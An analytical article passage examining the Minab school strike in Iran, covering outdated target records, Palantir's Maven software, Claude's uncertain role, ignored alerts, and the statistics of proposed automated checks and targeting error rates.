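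Officials involved in the Pentagon's review gave Bloomberg a third explanation, according to Torpey. They cited three failures: bad intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on Maven. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. This may fit with CNN's account. If the alerts appeared in another program but not in Maven, Maven users could have assumed from the lack of a warning that someone had checked the target.

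Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in denying fault, but the officers who approved the strike also have an interest in putting some of the blame on the software.

Striking faster can do more harm even if the software adds no errors. If 1% of the records on a target list are wrong and nobody catches them, an army that strikes 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong target a day, and an army that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries are using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The Arms Control Association reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors in the campaign, but AI's part in the Minab strike remains unclear.

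These explanations are largely compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it for years before the war. Maven then helped put the site on the first day's target list, and haste and misplaced trust made it less likely that anyone would notice the error.

The role of Claude, the language model used within Maven, is less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Even if Claude did suggest targets, the school was probably on an American list before the model existed.

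### An investigation still unpublished

The Pentagon had apparently not published its investigation by early December 2026. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News, a partisan site relaying a Bloomberg report, said that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would be released after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The public therefore knows about the findings mainly through anonymous officials.

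It is unclear whether anyone at Minab used either of two checks that might have caught the error. The first is target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The second is a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can request the comparison if something looks odd.

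It is also unknown why Maven recommended the site, whether its users saw the alerts about old intelligence, or how many other targets had such alerts. The number of alerts matters because a commander who ignores a warning about one building makes a different mistake than if the same warning applied to half the list.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the Americans acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. That finding does not imply that they knew the building was a school. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

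Secrecy may also have made further mistakes more likely. The military normally assesses a major strike in three stages, and in the third, analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although others were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Even so, officers could have used an early warning about outdated records before investigators decided who was at fault.

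### Correct information in the wrong place

The correct information existed before the Minab strike in commercial satellite images, on a public map and in an analyst's note, so scarce data did not cause the strike. The official record was out of date, and the note was in a system that the planners did not use. The case therefore supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that armies often lack current and trustworthy data, but ordinary record-keeping could have prevented this shortage.

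The Pentagon had fewer people to keep its records. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one, according to Torpey. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. A Central Command spokesman denied to TribLIVE that only one person was doing this work, but gave no other number. TribLIVE also quotes a former Pentagon employee who said that the list of sites American forces must not attack was known to be out of date, and that work to update it had stopped under Hegseth. DIA had given Iran's navy less attention than China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

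The case offers little evidence that the judgment premise explains the error. Everyone involved would presumably have agreed that a working school was not a target, and Albergotti's experts say it would have come off the list if anyone had identified it. Commanders did have to judge how much delay to accept to verify old targets, but they appear to have decided that themselves rather than leaving it to a machine.

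### Several reviews of one record

Analysts, Central Command's officers, military lawyers and the final reviewers should all have had a chance to stop the strike. But extra reviews add little when every reviewer starts from the same false record, because the same error can mislead them all. For example, a lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base will conclude that it is a lawful target, which would be correct if the record were true.

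The alerts could have prompted an independent check. All four things that error correction needs were available: the alerts as a sign of trouble, newer images that could show the truth, years in which to look at them, and the option to postpone the attack, since the target was a fixed building. But commanders were able to go ahead without resolving the alerts.

Alerts based on age are also easy to dismiss. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records are old enough to trigger one, and six of those 600 are wrong. A commander who ignores an alert will be right 99% of the time, and may come to see the alerts as a formality. Ignoring them is still a bad policy if one of the six is a school. Software could instead block any old target until someone attaches a recent image and signs for it. That would slow the opening attack, so commanders would probably want a way to override the block. Investigators would at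 least know who had used the override.

### Would an automatic comparison have caught it?

Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. This would very probably have flagged the Minab school, because it was on the map. Software that compared satellite images from before and after the base was divided could also have flagged the new walls, entrances and pitch.

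It is less certain that a flag would have prevented the strike. A warning that the map shows a school is harder to ignore than a warning that the record is old, but the 2019 note was also specific, and it never reached the planners. The result of the comparison would have to appear in the program the planners used, and someone would have to resolve any discrepancy before the target could go forward.

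Palantir added a feature of this kind after the strike. It rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many sites it flags or how many of those flags are false.

Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are actually civilian sites, and the comparison flags nine of them. The workload then depends on the number of false alarms, and that number depends on how broad the rule is.

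| Rule | Wrong targets flagged, of 10 | Correct targets flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that reveal a wrong target | Time at 30 minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: flags 10% of correct targets | 9 | 99 | 8% | 54 hours |
| Broad: flags 50% of correct targets | 9 | 495 | 2% | 252 hours |

A rule that flags only a school at the aim point would be narrow, and one that flags any school within a few hundred metres could be very broad in a city. Ten people could check all the flags from the narrow rule in less than a working day, and one person would need almost seven working days. Ten people would need about three days to check the flags from the broad rule, which is short compared with the decades it took to compile the list.

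Many of the false alarms would also be useful. A barracks beside a school may be a lawful target, but planners need to know about the school to estimate the harm to civilians and to choose which weapon to use and when to strike.

Public maps also have errors. They may not show a new clinic, and they certainly won't show families sheltering in an empty barracks. An enemy could also add a false school to a map to protect a base, so a match with a protected site should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list. Recent images are a partly independent check, though a converted building may look much the same from above. Minab was an easy case because the conversion had left many visible signs.

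### One strike is not an error rate

The error rate of AI-assisted targeting can't be calculated by dividing one school by 1,000 targets, which would give 0.1%. The public learned about Minab because so many children died. If a missile hit a disused warehouse that the database listed as an arms store, probably no newspaper would investigate, so the number of known mistakes is only a minimum. It is also unclear whether to divide by the first day's targets, all 13,000 from the first month, or only those with old records.

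Even if investigators had examined all 1,000 first-day targets and found exactly one mistake, they could not have estimated the underlying error rate precisely. If each target counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. They also could not have determined what Maven had contributed, because there is no figure for how often officers with the same database and deadline would have chosen wrong targets without Maven.

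The Pentagon could estimate its targeting error rate by taking a random sample of the targets it struck and having analysts who had not worked on them compare each record with imagery from just before the attack. If they found no mistakes in 300 records, the error rate would probably be below 1%, which could still mean as many as 130 wrong targets among the 13,000.
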